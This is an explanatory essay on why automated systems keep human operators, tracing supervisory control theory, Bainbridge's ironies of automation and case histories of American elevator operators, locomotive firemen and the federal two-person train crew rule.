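# Why automated systems keep human operators: case histories from elevators to AI

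## The question, the terms and the rival explanations

On London's Victoria line, a train operator shuts the doors, presses two start buttons and watches as the train accelerates, holds a safe speed and stops at the next station by itself. Trains on the line have run this way since 1968, and every train still has an operator.

Many machines have had a human operator for years or decades after they became able to do the operator's main task. City elevators did, and freight trains, airliners, military drones, missile batteries, robotaxis and medical software have, or have had, someone in a comparable position. Some of those people have since gone, and others show no sign of going. There are several plausible explanations for why anyone kept them and what decides when they leave, but the explanations are hard to tell apart.

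### Supervising a machine

The Victoria line operator's job is a case of supervisory control, in which a machine does the task and a person sets its goals, watches it and can intervene. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did much to establish the term. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, gave the supervisor six functions: planning, giving the machine its commands, monitoring it, noticing when it fails or finishes, intervening in an emergency, and learning from experience. On a metro, other staff plan the service and set the routes, which leaves the operator to monitor, notice and intervene.

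Supervisors of automated systems differ a good deal in how much they supervise. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020), a history of the field, compares the supervisor's role to that of a boss with a human subordinate. It also mentions the worker who stands beside an industrial robot in case something goes wrong, but the comparison fits that worker much less well.

A person's power over an automated system depends partly on whether the machine waits for approval. The National Research Council's *Automation* (1997), a chapter from an American study of air traffic control, reprints Sheridan's ten-level scale, which runs from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores people altogether. At level five the computer acts only if a person approves, and that person is "in the loop". At level six it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time, and the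 person is "on the loop". From level seven upwards, people find out what the computer did only after it has acted, if at all. One job can mix these levels. A Victoria line train will not leave the platform until the operator presses the buttons, but once it is moving it needs no approval, and the operator can only stop it.

Someone who has only two seconds to veto a machine's action, or who cannot see what the machine is reacting to, has nominal control, meaning formal responsibility for the machine without much practical ability to change what it does. Engineers saw this problem early. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop of nine specialists, called their profession "neophytes" at designing systems in which a person "nominally directs and oversees" what a computer controls.

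### Who does what on an automated train

Railways have the most exact vocabulary for describing how work is divided between people and machines. International standards define five grades of automation (GoA), and each higher grade moves more functions from staff to the system.

| Grade | Usual name | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoA0 | On-sight | Little beyond working the points | The driver keeps clear of other trains, judges the speed and does everything else |
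| GoA1 | Non-automated | Secures the route and the distance between trains; partly supervises speed | The driver accelerates, brakes, watches the track, sees to the doors and handles emergencies |
| GoA2 | Semi-automated | Also ensures a safe speed, accelerates and brakes | The driver, in the cab, watches the track, sees to the doors and safe departure, and handles emergencies |
| GoA3 | Driverless | Also guards against hitting obstacles and people on the track | An attendant on board handles emergencies and may see to the doors |
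| GoA4 | Unattended | Also runs the doors, the departure and the train's entry into service | Nobody has to be on board; control-room staff may handle emergencies |

Automatic train operation (ATO), the equipment that accelerates, brakes and stops the train, is introduced at GoA2, the Victoria line's grade. Published versions of the scale differ in how they assign acceleration and braking at this grade. In *Automated Metros*, Klemenz and Norrenbrock (2014), then consultants at the German firm DB International, assign them to the system. *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), from the British regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, assigns them to staff, with a note that technical systems may carry out a staff responsibility. The note matters more than the discrepancy because it allows a person to be responsible for something a machine does.

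The grades describe the staff a railway needs, but some railways employ more. RTSC, a transport research group at Imperial College London, found that some metros with GoA4 lines put an attendant on every train anyway, for example to help customers. It called this "Attended GoA4". An employee on board is therefore not proof that the train needs one.

### What "could operate alone" means

People who argue about whether a machine still needs its operator often have different achievements in mind. One is a successful demonstration. Engineers were already experimenting with driverless trains in the 1920s, but the people who run a demonstration choose its conditions, so a success is weak evidence that the train could handle a rainy rush hour with a full platform.

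Normal service is a harder test, and GoA2 trains pass part of it. Thousands of times a day, they drive themselves from station to station in traffic with passengers aboard, but they still depend on the person in the cab to check that nobody is caught in the doors or lying on the track.

GoA4 does not require a train to manage alone in every emergency, and hardly any machine could. Under the Office of Rail and Road's principles, a train that stops after detecting an obstacle should move again only when an authorised person has recorded the suspected cause and how staff resolved it, and then released the train. There are also some emergencies that the system cannot detect in time. In May 2023, a construction crane fell onto the track near a station in Taichung, Taiwan, and a driverless train waiting at the platform set off and hit it.

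Suppose a manager says that trains have driven themselves since the 1960s, and a union official says that no train can lead passengers out of a smoky tunnel. They may both be right, but they disagree about which test should decide whether the operator stays. When someone claims that the operator was unnecessary by a certain date, it helps to ask which of these abilities the machine had by then.

Dates also mislead by making a job look like a stopgap just because it ended. Elevator operators had an ordinary occupation, whereas companies that test robotaxis put safety drivers in the cars as a stage of development and said so. The National Research Council noted that once a machine has taken over a function completely, as with the automatic elevator and a car's electric starter, people stop thinking of it as automation. Operators who left long ago are therefore easy to forget, and anyone who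 looks only at today's arguments will see mostly operators who stayed.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, is the best-known account of what happens to the operator who stays. It deals mainly with chemical plants, power stations and similar processes, with some examples from aircraft.

A designer who regards operators as unreliable tries to remove them. But designers make mistakes too, and their mistakes cause trouble once the plant is running. They also cannot remove the operator completely, because they do not know how to automate everything. The operator keeps the remaining tasks, which may be an arbitrary collection that nobody planned as a job. Usually the operator still has to monitor the automatic system and take over, or call someone who can, when it goes wrong.

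Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without use. After a long time spent only watching, an experienced operator who once adjusted the process smoothly with few actions may overshoot and correct, as an inexperienced one does. Yet operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong and unusual actions are needed, so they need more skill than ordinary manual work required.

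Knowledge also fades without use. People recall more easily what they use often, and they learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who must take over immediately has no such preparation and acts on minimal information.

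Bainbridge thought monitoring was close to impossible, though it looks like the easier duty. Laboratory work on vigilance indicated that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Later experiments have measured this in more realistic settings. An alarm can detect problems instead, but someone then has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can make the operator keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the computer is used because it decides faster and better than a person, the operator cannot check its decisions in real time.

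So automation takes away the easy parts of the job, which gave operators practice for the hard parts. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She suggested a period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, practice on simulators, although a simulator cannot present a fault that nobody has thought of. Where a process can be shut down simply and cheaply, she recommended automatic shutdown. An aircraft in flight cannot be shut down, because someone or something must keep it stable.

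Strauch (2017), in a tribute also titled *Ironies of Automation*, counted some 1,800 scholarly works that had cited Bainbridge's paper and judged the problems she described still unresolved. Her argument undermines the assumption that a person who sits beside a reliable machine is, for that reason alone, a working safeguard. It does not settle whether to keep the operator. A reader could take it as a reason to give operators more real work, or to finish the automation and remove them.

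### Five explanations

The simplest explanation for keeping an operator is that part of the job remains. These residual tasks include operating doors, evacuating people, repairing faults and handling whatever the designers failed to foresee. The National Research Council argued generally that no complex system can be guaranteed never to fail, and that people seem better than machines at improvising when one does. Klemenz and Norrenbrock argued more narrowly that staff on board metros do not make the trains more reliable, but could make passengers significantly safer by informing them and organising an evacuation. If residual tasks are the reason, the operator should go when those tasks are automated or given to other staff, rather than stay for decades afterwards.

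Liability also gives a company a motive to keep an operator, as long as courts and the public blame the person at the controls first after an accident. If this explanation is right, companies will remove the operator when the law shifts the blame to someone else, such as the manufacturer or the owner, even if the machine has not changed.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named one form of the liability explanation. She coined "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that, while a car's crumple zone protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest operator. Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and within two weeks a front-page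 headline blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Elish does not deny that their actions made the accident worse, but she argues that accounts of the accident largely left out the designers, managers and regulators who had shaped those actions.

She also allows that a moral crumple zone can arise by accident, so an operator who ends up with the blame was not necessarily kept for that purpose. Showing that an operator was kept because of liability requires evidence that somebody wanted a person there to bear it.

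The trust explanation is that operators stay because passengers, patients and voters do not trust a machine working alone. Bainbridge expected people to remain partly "because the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component". If so, operators should disappear once the public gets used to the machine, and a bad accident might bring them back. Klemenz and Norrenbrock, however, considered passengers' reluctance to ride driverless trains "more of a perception than a reality", given how many people already rode them, though they were consultants to the industry. The operator's own trust in the machine is a separate matter. Too much of it produces automation complacency, in which people check a machine less after finding it reliable.

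Operators also have interests, and some have unions, licences or professional bodies to defend them. According to the explanation from organised labour and professional interest, operators stay because they can make their removal costly, and go when their bargaining power falls. Their interests go beyond pay. Bainbridge knew of a plant where operators switched the process to manual at night unless management was present, and she observed that workers whose jobs had shrunk to monitoring held on to high pay as the last sign of their former status.

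The last explanation is conversion cost, which is what the owner must spend on track, vehicles, buildings or procedures before the operator can leave. For a new metro line, Klemenz and Norrenbrock estimated that train control costs about 5% more at GoA3 than at GoA2, and that the extra software for GoA4 adds another 10%. They thought the difference marginal compared with the savings on staff. An old line, however, may need new trains, new signalling and platform barriers. UITP, the international public transport association, warns in *Brownfield metro automations considerations for GoA4 GoA3 and GoA2 upgrade projects* that full automation is a far less obvious choice for such lines. If conversion cost explains why the operator remains, the operator should go when the equipment wears out and the owner has to replace it anyway.

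More than one of these explanations can be true of the same machine, and some of their predictions are the same. A new metro line has neither old signalling to replace nor drivers with jobs to defend, so an unattended new line next to a staffed old one fits the conversion-cost and organised-labour explanations equally well. Cases where only one condition changed are more informative, such as an old line that lost its drivers while their union was still strong, or an operator who stayed after the last residual task had gone.

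## Elevators in American cities, 1890s to 1970s

Elevator operators are the usual example of workers who kept their jobs because the public was afraid of a machine. In the popular version, told by the journalist Steve Henn in his American public radio report *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, the industry had a driverless elevator by 1900, but "people hated it". By his account, passengers agreed to ride without an operator only after a strike stopped New York in 1945 and the industry tried to win them over with reassuring advertisements and recorded voices.

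Driverless elevators existed by 1900, but operators remained in office towers until the 1950s. *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, a series in the trade magazine Elevator World by Lee Gray, an architectural historian whom Henn interviewed, suggests that technical limits, rather than passengers' distrust, caused most of the delay. The driverless elevators of 1900 could not have done the work of an office elevator, however much passengers trusted them.

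### The push-button elevator of 1900

In an ordinary elevator of the 1890s, the operator started the car, judged when to slow down and tried to stop level with the floor. Inventors wanted to replace this skill with buttons. John Clark, a Boston engineer, patented a two-button system in 1886, but the passenger had to keep pressing a button until the car arrived. In 1891 Andrew Coyle of Washington designed a car with a button for each floor that needed only one push. When someone stepped in, their weight triggered a switch that disconnected the call buttons on the landings, so nobody outside could move the car. This meant the elevator could serve only one passenger or party at a time, a limit that Elevator World attributes to the electrical circuits of the day.

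John Ihlder, an engineer at the manufacturer Otis, designed a push-button elevator that sold. A chain from the motor turned a drum as the car moved, so the drum's position matched the car's position in the shaft. Electrical contacts pressing on the drum stopped the car at the chosen floor. The car slowed before it stopped, and it could not move while a door was open. Otis sold the machine from 1898, mainly for private houses. Its January 1902 brochure had a drawing of a girl on tiptoe pressing the button. Otis was therefore using children in its advertising more than forty years before the 1945 strike, although Henn's report dates such advertisements to after the strike.

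The Franklin Institute, an engineering society in Philadelphia, gave the designers a medal. Its committee, quoted in Elevator World, said the work was difficult because unskilled people would use the machine with nobody nearby to correct mistakes, so the designers had to provide for every combination of buttons and doors in advance. If a building had an attendant, the committee said, the designer could leave a great deal to the attendant's discretion.

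Few of those combinations occur in a family house, but in an office tower at nine in the morning, dozens of people on different floors want the car at once. New York City's building code later called the early type of elevator "single automatic operation", which *Article 14. Elevators* (1938) defines as a system where, once someone has pressed a button, pressing any other has no effect until the car has finished responding to the first. A clerk travelling alone to the tenth floor would therefore have kept everyone else waiting.

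The early cars could also stop accurately only at fairly low speeds, and passengers had to work the doors. Gray counts eight steps in a trip: call the car, open the doors, enter, close the doors, press a floor button, open the doors, leave, and close them again. If the last passenger forgot to close the doors after leaving, the car stayed where it was. One inventor in the 1890s planned a notice on every landing to warn people of this, and an alarm to remind anyone who left a door open.

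### Automatic cars with an operator inside

Engineers solved two of these problems in the 1920s. Automatic levelling let fast cars stop accurately. Then, in 1925, an Otis team under David Lindquist applied for patents on a system that could store many calls and answer them in a sensible order. If a passenger started down from the eighth floor while others were waiting to go down from the fifth and third, the car stopped at the fifth and then the third, whichever call had come first. In a bank of cars, only one stopped for each call, and when demand was light a single car answered most of the calls.

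Otis offered this "collective control" without an operator for apartment houses and other buildings with light traffic. For busy buildings, it offered a version with an operator, often called signal control. The operator pressed the floor buttons for the passengers, closed the doors and started the car, which then ran and stopped by itself. The work is divided in a similar way on a Victoria line train. A third version, for department stores, stopped at every floor, and Elevator World notes that this gave the operator time to announce the merchandise.

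The doors seem to have been one reason that signal control, the version for busy buildings, kept an operator. Signal-control cars had power doors, which opened automatically and closed when the operator moved a lever. The version without an operator had hand-worked doors, although power doors were on the market. Otis did not explain why, but Gray suggests that the power doors of the time may have seemed unsafe with no operator present. Gray also reads the elaborate control panel in one of the 1925 patents as a sign that the inventors were reluctant to remove the operator from large buildings, which would be a kind of distrust among engineers rather than passengers.

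Some owners bought a stopgap called dual control, a switch between operator and push-button operation. An operator ran the car during the morning, noon and evening rush hours, and passengers ran it themselves the rest of the day. This is good evidence that passengers' fear was not the main reason for having operators, because the passengers and the car were the same all day and only the traffic changed. If anything, a nervous passenger would have wanted company more when the car was empty.

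Apartment residents accepted self-service elevators early. New York City first allowed them in apartment buildings in the 1920s, and according to The Cooperator, a publication for the city's apartment owners, the number of apartment houses with elevators then grew dramatically. Owners stood to save on wages. An Otis employee told a convention of building managers in 1927 that two elevators in round-the-clock service needed four operators, at about $4,000 a year.

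In the tallest buildings, meanwhile, automatic controls could run elevators faster than human operators could. New York had limited elevators to 700 feet a minute since 1911, based on what a human operator could manage, but the architects of the Empire State Building needed up to 1,200. *Safety Standards Enable Elevators to Reach New Heights* (2021), from ASME, the American engineering society that writes the national elevator code, describes how Otis installed automatically controlled cars capable of the higher speed and ran them at 700 feet a minute until the city changed its rule. The building kept its operators for another three decades.

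### The operator's other tasks

An operator who no longer drove still had plenty to do, and manufacturers had to find a substitute for each task.

| What the operator did | What replaced it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped level with the floor | Automatic levelling | Early 1920s |
| Stopped for waiting passengers in a sensible order | Collective and signal control | From 1925 |
| Closed the doors without hitting anyone | Doors that detect a passenger and reverse | 1950 |
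| Left the lobby at the right moment, on a starter's orders | Automatic group control | About 1950 |
| Passed by waiting passengers when the car was full | Switches under the car floor | By 1953 |
| Made people wait while others got off | A flashing "OUT" sign | 1954 |
| Announced floors, gave directions and calmed people | Recorded voices | 1954–55 |
| Got help in a breakdown | Alarm bell, telephone or loudspeaker | By the mid-1950s |
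| Kept an eye on strangers | Television cameras and mirrors | Cameras by 1963 |

Some of these substitutes worked better than others. In an advertisement, Otis (1960) said that the doors it had announced ten years earlier had an electronic zone in front of their edges, from the floor to shoulder height, and reversed before they touched anyone. Crowding was harder to deal with. According to Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design*, Charles Lerch, a former Otis employee in Chicago, thought weighing the load was unreliable because people's weights vary so much, so he designed a floor of sprung panels that measured how much of the space people were standing on. Lerch also invented the "OUT" sign, which was first installed in a 12-storey building in San Antonio and may never have been installed anywhere else. Since no device could reliably keep passengers out of a full car,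 the 1955 national code required passenger elevators to withstand a 25% overload.

Building codes mostly changed after the equipment did. An exception was New York's ban on self-service elevators in apartment houses, which delayed their use there until the 1920s. By 1938, the city's code defined a self-service elevator simply as one that passengers operate with buttons, and local rules elsewhere that required a competent operator in every passenger car exempted fully automatic ones. New York later required tall buildings to have someone available at all times who could run an elevator for the fire department, but did not require an operator in every car. The New York City Administrative Code's *Section 27-982* requires emergency signal equipment in elevators that run without an operator, and a code published by the International Code Council requires a mirror in self-service apartment elevators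 so that people can see who is inside before they enter. ASME mentions that insurance companies helped draft the early city rules, but that does not show that their insurance policies required attendants.

### The strike of 1945

On 24 September 1945, three weeks after the end of the Second World War, building workers in Manhattan went on strike over a federal board's decision on their wages and hours. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the strike involved about 15,000 workers and lasted six days. Freeman (2021), in *Working Class New York*, says the strikers included elevator operators, doormen, porters, firemen and maintenance workers. More than a million and a half people stayed at home or milled about in the streets. Freeman cites an estimate that the strike cost the economy $100 million and says that federal tax collections fell by $8 million a day.

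Henn's report turned this into "a hundred million dollars in lost taxes", which cannot be right, since six days at $8 million come to $48 million. Reports from the week of the strike were vaguer. Cables from New York in a New Zealand newspaper, the Timaru Herald, gave 11,000 strikers on the first day and "hundreds of thousands" of idle workers on the second, with 2,000 business buildings affected (*Liftmen Strike*, 1945; *Commercial Life Paralysed*, 1945). On the fifth day, Mayor Fiorello La Guardia put the cost to employers and workers at "millions of dollars" (*Lift Workers’ Strike*, 1945). The number of strikers is reliable, but the $100 million is a rough estimate at best.

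Self-service elevators would not have brought everyone to work. About 250,000 garment workers were idle, and Freeman says they stayed out under "an unwritten law" to respect picket lines.

Governor Thomas Dewey pressed both sides to accept an arbitrator, whose terms favoured the strikers. The strike gave owners a reason to want elevators without operators, and Henn says they demanded a change. But an earlier strike, in March 1936, had also given them a reason. According to Time magazine, it left New York buildings without elevators for 15 days, and then the operators came back. In both 1936 and 1945, the owner of a busy tower could not buy a system that would manage rush-hour traffic without operators.

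### Self-service reaches the office tower

That system arrived in about 1950, and Otis sold it as Autotronic. Signal control already sent the first suitable car to each call, but somebody still had to manage the whole bank. In a typical tower the cars left the lobby in rotation at regular intervals, and at the Woolworth Building a dispatcher followed each one on a board of lamps. The new group control managed the bank automatically and changed the pattern with the time of day. In the morning it made as many up trips as possible, and at quitting time it gave priority to down trips.

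An early installation was in an insurance company's building in Evanston, Illinois. Time's *Goods & Services* reported Otis's statement that the system made self-service practical in busy office buildings "for the first time", and that it cost only 2½% more to install than cars with operators. But in May 1950 Joshua Shirley, an Otis construction supervisor, applied for a patent on cars that an operator would run from the lobby by closed-circuit television, freeing the operator's space in the car. Shirley wrote that elevators without operators were "not practical in office buildings" with heavy traffic.

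Once the equipment worked, passengers' distrust did delay the switch to self-service. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* quotes a 1954 *New Yorker* article about a Manhattan elevator that played recorded instructions. The article said the public "remains leery" of self-service. It reported that most elevators going into the city's big new buildings were automatic, but that operators would run them until the owners thought tenants "brave enough to do their own button pushing". The elevators could already run without these operators, who were there because passengers distrusted self-service. They did not last long, and by 1960 hardly anyone was installing an elevator that needed an operator.

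The unions also cited safety. *Chicago Union Opens Drive Against Automatic Elevators* (Pessimists Archive, 1953), a news item, describes how Local 65, which represented 4,000 operators and starters, took its case to tenants. Its president, Martin Dwyer, told them that automatic elevators would not lower their rent and that operators, who carried badges and had some police powers, could have prevented robberies and even murders. Manufacturers said Chicago then led the country in fully automatic office elevators, so unionised operators had evidently not kept them out.

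New York had 35,000 elevator operators in 1950 and 10,000 in 1963, according to Thomas Shortman, a union president, in Realtime1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963). The Empire State Building had not yet converted. It planned to spend $2 million on 58 automatic elevators by the end of 1965, dismiss 65 of its 100 operators and recover the money within five years, which implies a saving of about $6,000 a year for each operator dismissed. Self-service added 2½% to the price of elevators in a new building, but owners of old buildings had to replace equipment that still worked. The cost of conversion therefore explains better than fear does why many operators stayed through the 1950s and into the 1960s.

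Some riders were still afraid in 1963, but now they feared other passengers. Young women waited to board until a car had half a dozen people in it, and doormen in some newer buildings watched camera feeds from the lobby. Some people now shared Dwyer's concern about crime, but owners kept removing operators.

### Distrust or missing technology

Missing technology explains nearly all of the delay in removing operators from office towers in the first 25 years after 1900, when a car without an operator could answer only one call at a time. The causes are harder to separate over the next 25 years. Automatic control of busy banks was incomplete, doors were a hazard, and ASME notes that the Second World War virtually froze development. Yet engineers had most of the parts by 1926, and they might have finished sooner if they had expected passengers to accept the result. Gray told Henn of people who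 walked into a driverless car, looked around for the operator and walked out. But apartment dwellers rode without operators throughout those years, so fear was probably not the main obstacle in offices. Passengers' distrust clearly kept operators in place only after 1950, for perhaps five or ten years.

In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, the economist Bessen (2016) tracked the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 American census (news reports usually say 270) through 2010. Many had disappeared, some because demand fell, as with boarding-house keepers, and others because their technology became obsolete, as with telegraph operators. Elevator operator was the only occupation whose disappearance Bessen attributed largely to automation.

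This shows that machines seldom take over every task in an occupation, but partial automation can still reduce employment, and Bessen gives typesetters as an example. The count also depends on how one classifies each occupation's disappearance. Bessen does not regard an airline's ticket kiosk as automation, because it passes the agent's work to the traveller, but a self-service elevator also leaves the passenger to press the buttons.

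Bessen's distinction between partial and complete automation helps explain why the number of operators collapsed so late. A signal-control car of 1930 did most of the operator's original work, but it still needed one operator on a full wage. Owners saved almost nothing on staff until they automated the operator's last task, which saved them the whole wage at once.

A few operators remain where people still want them. Elevator World's *The Same as It Was* reports that people protested when New York's transit authority announced plans to reassign the two dozen operators who worked in five of its deepest subway stations.

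## The second crew member on American trains

Elevator operators lost their tasks one at a time, but locomotive firemen lost their main task all at once when diesel engines replaced steam. On a steam engine, the fireman fed the fire under the boiler while the engineer, or driver, ran the train. Diesel engines have no fire to feed, but American railroads kept putting firemen in the cab. In 1963, some 33,000 firemen were still riding on diesel freight and yard engines.

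### The fireman on the diesel

The job survived because the firemen's union wrote it into contracts early. Diesels appeared in the late 1920s, and from 1933 the Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen made agreements with individual railroads to keep a "fireman-helper" on them. In 1937 nearly every American railroad signed the National Diesel Agreement, which put a fireman on practically every diesel, according to the federal appeals court opinion in *Brotherhood of Railroad Trainmen v. the Akron & Barberton Belt Railroad Company* (Leventhal, 1967). A new agreement in 1950 kept similar terms.

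The railroads probably thought they were conceding little. Steam still pulled nearly all their trains in 1937, so a promise about diesels covered few jobs. Twenty years later, almost every locomotive was a diesel.

The agreement exempted locomotives with less than 90,000 pounds on their driving wheels, and General Electric sold a small switching engine that weighed 88,000. The union fought over even these engines, and in November 1947 it sent a strike ballot to its members on the Pennsylvania Railroad, with a letter about three 88,000-pound yard diesels that the company was running without firemen. The dispute reached an emergency board, a panel that the President appoints to investigate when a rail strike threatens. The board's *PEB 061 Report* of 1948 describes the dispute. A year later the union had claims about both road and yard diesels before another board, which produced Taylor, Lewis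 and Osborne's *PEB 070 Report*.

When firemen no longer had a fire to tend, the union pointed to their other work. The fireman sat on the left side of the cab and watched the track and signals that the engineer, on the right, could not see well. He could also take over if the engineer fell ill. Most engineers had started as firemen and learned their trade in that job.

The railroads called this "featherbedding", or paying people for work that nobody needs. They argued that on most road freight trains a brakeman already rode in the cab and could watch the left side, and that a pedal the engineer had to hold down would stop the train if the engineer collapsed. The union's argument about needing a lookout was stronger in the yards, where brakemen spent much of their time on the ground. Its argument about training justified some firemen, but hardly one for every engineer on every shift.

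In 1956 the railroads proposed letting managers decide when a train needed a fireman, but they dropped the plan and accepted a three-year moratorium. When it ended in 1959, they gave formal notice that they wanted to remove firemen from freight and yard engines. The unions responded in 1960 by demanding more firemen, and at least a conductor and two brakemen on every train. A commission appointed by President Eisenhower reported in 1962, and the railroads broadly accepted its findings, but the unions did not.

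By March 1963 the two sides had used every procedure in the Railway Labor Act, which governs rail disputes, except one last emergency board, and that failed too. The unions rejected President Kennedy's offer to have Supreme Court Justice Arthur Goldberg arbitrate. In August, with a strike imminent, Congress passed a law that sent the dispute to a seven-member board and made its decision binding. Congress had never before ordered compulsory arbitration to prevent a national rail strike, according to *PEB 177 Report*, by a later emergency board.

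### How the job ended

The arbitrators' decision, Award 282, let nearly 200 railroads eliminate 90% of their firemen's posts. Time reported that the arbitrators found almost all the firemen on diesel freight and yard engines "not necessary".

The arbitrators let the railroads cut firemen's posts but protected the firemen themselves according to length of service. A fireman with more than ten years of active service kept a job until retirement or resignation. Those with between two and ten years were entitled to a comparable job, and newer ones got severance pay of up to six months' wages. By the time Leventhal wrote, the railroads had removed 18,000 firemen, paid about $36 million in separation benefits and found comparable jobs for 1,200.

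The award ran for only two years, with a short extension for the firemen to March 1966, and the union expected the old diesel agreement to come back when it expired. The appeals court disagreed, because under the Railway Labor Act existing work rules stay in force until one side goes through the Act's slow procedure for changing them. That principle had helped to keep firemen on diesels since the 1930s, when no railroad could simply let the agreement lapse, but now it kept them off by leaving the award's rules in force.

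The dispute was still in court in January 1970, when Corcoran (1970), in *Bangor and Aroostook Railroad Company v. Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen*, considered how many workers were needed to move freight. The *PEB 177 Report* says it would be useless to burden the President with such well-known arguments. In 1972, the railroads and the United Transportation Union, which the firemen's brotherhood had joined, settled the dispute by agreeing to phase out firemen's jobs on freight trains as the people holding them left, and to hire new firemen mainly as trainee engineers. Another agreement in 1985 dealt with most of what remained.

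Organised labour is the main reason the fireman's job lasted so long. Firemen still had some real work on diesels, but not much, and the railroads didn't have to convert any equipment because the diesels already ran without a fireman's help. The union's strength depended heavily on law. It won its contract when the terms cost the railroads little, and the Railway Labor Act then made that contract very hard to undo. Removing the post took an act of Congress and years of guaranteed jobs for the people who held it. Airlines and their unions fought a similar battle over the flight engineer.

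### From five people to two

Freight crews kept shrinking after the firemen left. The average train had about five people in the 1960s and two by the 1990s, an engineer and a conductor. The engineer does nearly all the driving. The conductor is in charge of the crew, keeps track of the cars and their contents, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns, which can mean walking back along a two-mile-long train to find a broken coupling.

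Railroads cite positive train control (PTC) when they argue against keeping the conductor. A computer on the locomotive holds a map of the line and tracks the train's position. It receives radio updates on how far the train may go, which way the switches ahead are set, and where track crews are working. It uses the train's speed, length and weight to calculate where braking must begin, warns the engineer, and applies the brakes if the engineer does not react. In 2008, after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people, Congress ordered railroads to install PTC, and they finished at the end of 2020.

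PTC prevents four kinds of accident: collisions between trains, derailments from excessive speed, trains running into work zones, and trains passing through a switch left in the wrong position. The engineer still works the throttle and brakes by hand, so a freight train with PTC is close to GoA1 in the railway grades of automation. The argument about the conductor therefore differs from the one about the elevator operator, because PTC has taken over only one part of the conductor's job, catching the engineer's mistakes.

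The conductor's other duties remain. Positive train control (PTC) will not stop a train for a truck on a crossing, and it cannot set a hand brake. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the American safety regulator, counted eight safety functions of a conductor that PTC does not perform. It also cited outages and startup failures in PTC, which railroads had only recently finished installing.

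### The two-person rule

In April 2024 the regulator made the second person compulsory. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) requires at least two crew members on a train, with exceptions for operations that it considers low in risk. The exceptions depend mostly on the size of the railroad:

| Railroad | What it must do to run with one person |
|---|---|
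| Small or regional, already doing so for two years | Notify the regulator, adopt safety rules and fit an alerter; hazardous cargo may continue if it was part of the operation |
| Small or regional, starting now without hazardous cargo | The same |
| Small or regional, starting now with hazardous cargo | Obtain approval by showing that one person is "as safe or safer" than two |
| Large (Class I) | Obtain the same approval, whatever the cargo |

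An alerter is a device in the cab that sounds an alarm if the engineer does nothing for a while, then stops the train if the engineer still does not respond. A railroad that needs approval must submit a detailed risk assessment, which the public can comment on for 60 days, and then report on safety every year.

The rule's history begins in July 2013, when a train carrying crude oil ran away and derailed at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, killing 47 people. Its only crew member had parked it for the night without setting enough hand brakes. Five months later, an oil train hit a derailed grain train at Casselton, North Dakota, and crew members helped keep the fire from spreading. The regulator proposed a two-person rule in 2016, withdrew it in 2019 and proposed a new one in 2022.

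Neither accident does much to settle whether trains need a second crew member. Canadian investigators could not conclude that the one-person crew had contributed to the Lac-Mégantic disaster, and the regulator said in 2019 that the cause was a failure to follow rules. A second person might have insisted on more hand brakes, or might have left for the hotel as well. At Casselton the extra crew members helped after the crash, but the regulator thought in 2019 that one person with a well-planned emergency procedure could have achieved the same.

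### What each side could show

The fullest account of the evidence is in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026), in which the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard challenges from six railroads and two trade associations. The majority and the dissenting judge reviewed the same record but disagreed about how strong the evidence was.

The regulator relied on six research reports about how train crews work. One described the engineer and conductor as a "joint cognitive system", meaning that they think through problems together. Others covered fatigue and the extra attention that new cab equipment requires. None compared the accident rates of one-person and two-person crews.

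It also cited a rise of more than 40% in the rate of accidents caused by human error between 2013 and 2022, and freight trains that are now sometimes nearly three miles long. These figures are weak support for the rule. Every large railroad had at least two people on its main-line trains, so the rise in the accident rate can hardly show what goes wrong without a second person, and if anything shows that two people still make mistakes.

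The best evidence came from people who had worked on trains. A former engineer told the regulator about a small child on the track who did not react to the horn or the bell. The conductor ran out onto the nose of the locomotive to wave the child away, and the engineer credited the conductor with saving the child's life. Others described conductors who uncoupled cars at a blocked crossing to let an ambulance through. A firefighters' union worried that an engineer alone might fail to tell emergency crews what the train was carrying. These accounts show that a second person sometimes matters a great deal, but not how often, or whether a roving employee in a truck could do some of the same work.

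The railroads argued mainly that the regulator had no data, and the regulator's own statements supported this. In 2016 it wrote that it lacked "reliable or conclusive statistical data" on whether one-person crews were more or less safe. It repeated this in 2019 and added that it knew of no accident that a second crew member would have prevented. In 2024 it said it did not have enough data to put a money value on the rule's benefits, but it defended acting to prevent a foreseeable kind of accident even if none had happened yet.

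The lack of data does not prove the railroads right, however. The Eleventh Circuit's majority noted that the railroads had not produced evidence that crew size makes no difference. Such evidence is hard to gather because few American trains run with one person, serious accidents are rare, and the regulator's accident form recorded how many crew members were on a train but not how many were in the controlling cab. In 2016 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, asked the regulator to record the number in the cab too.

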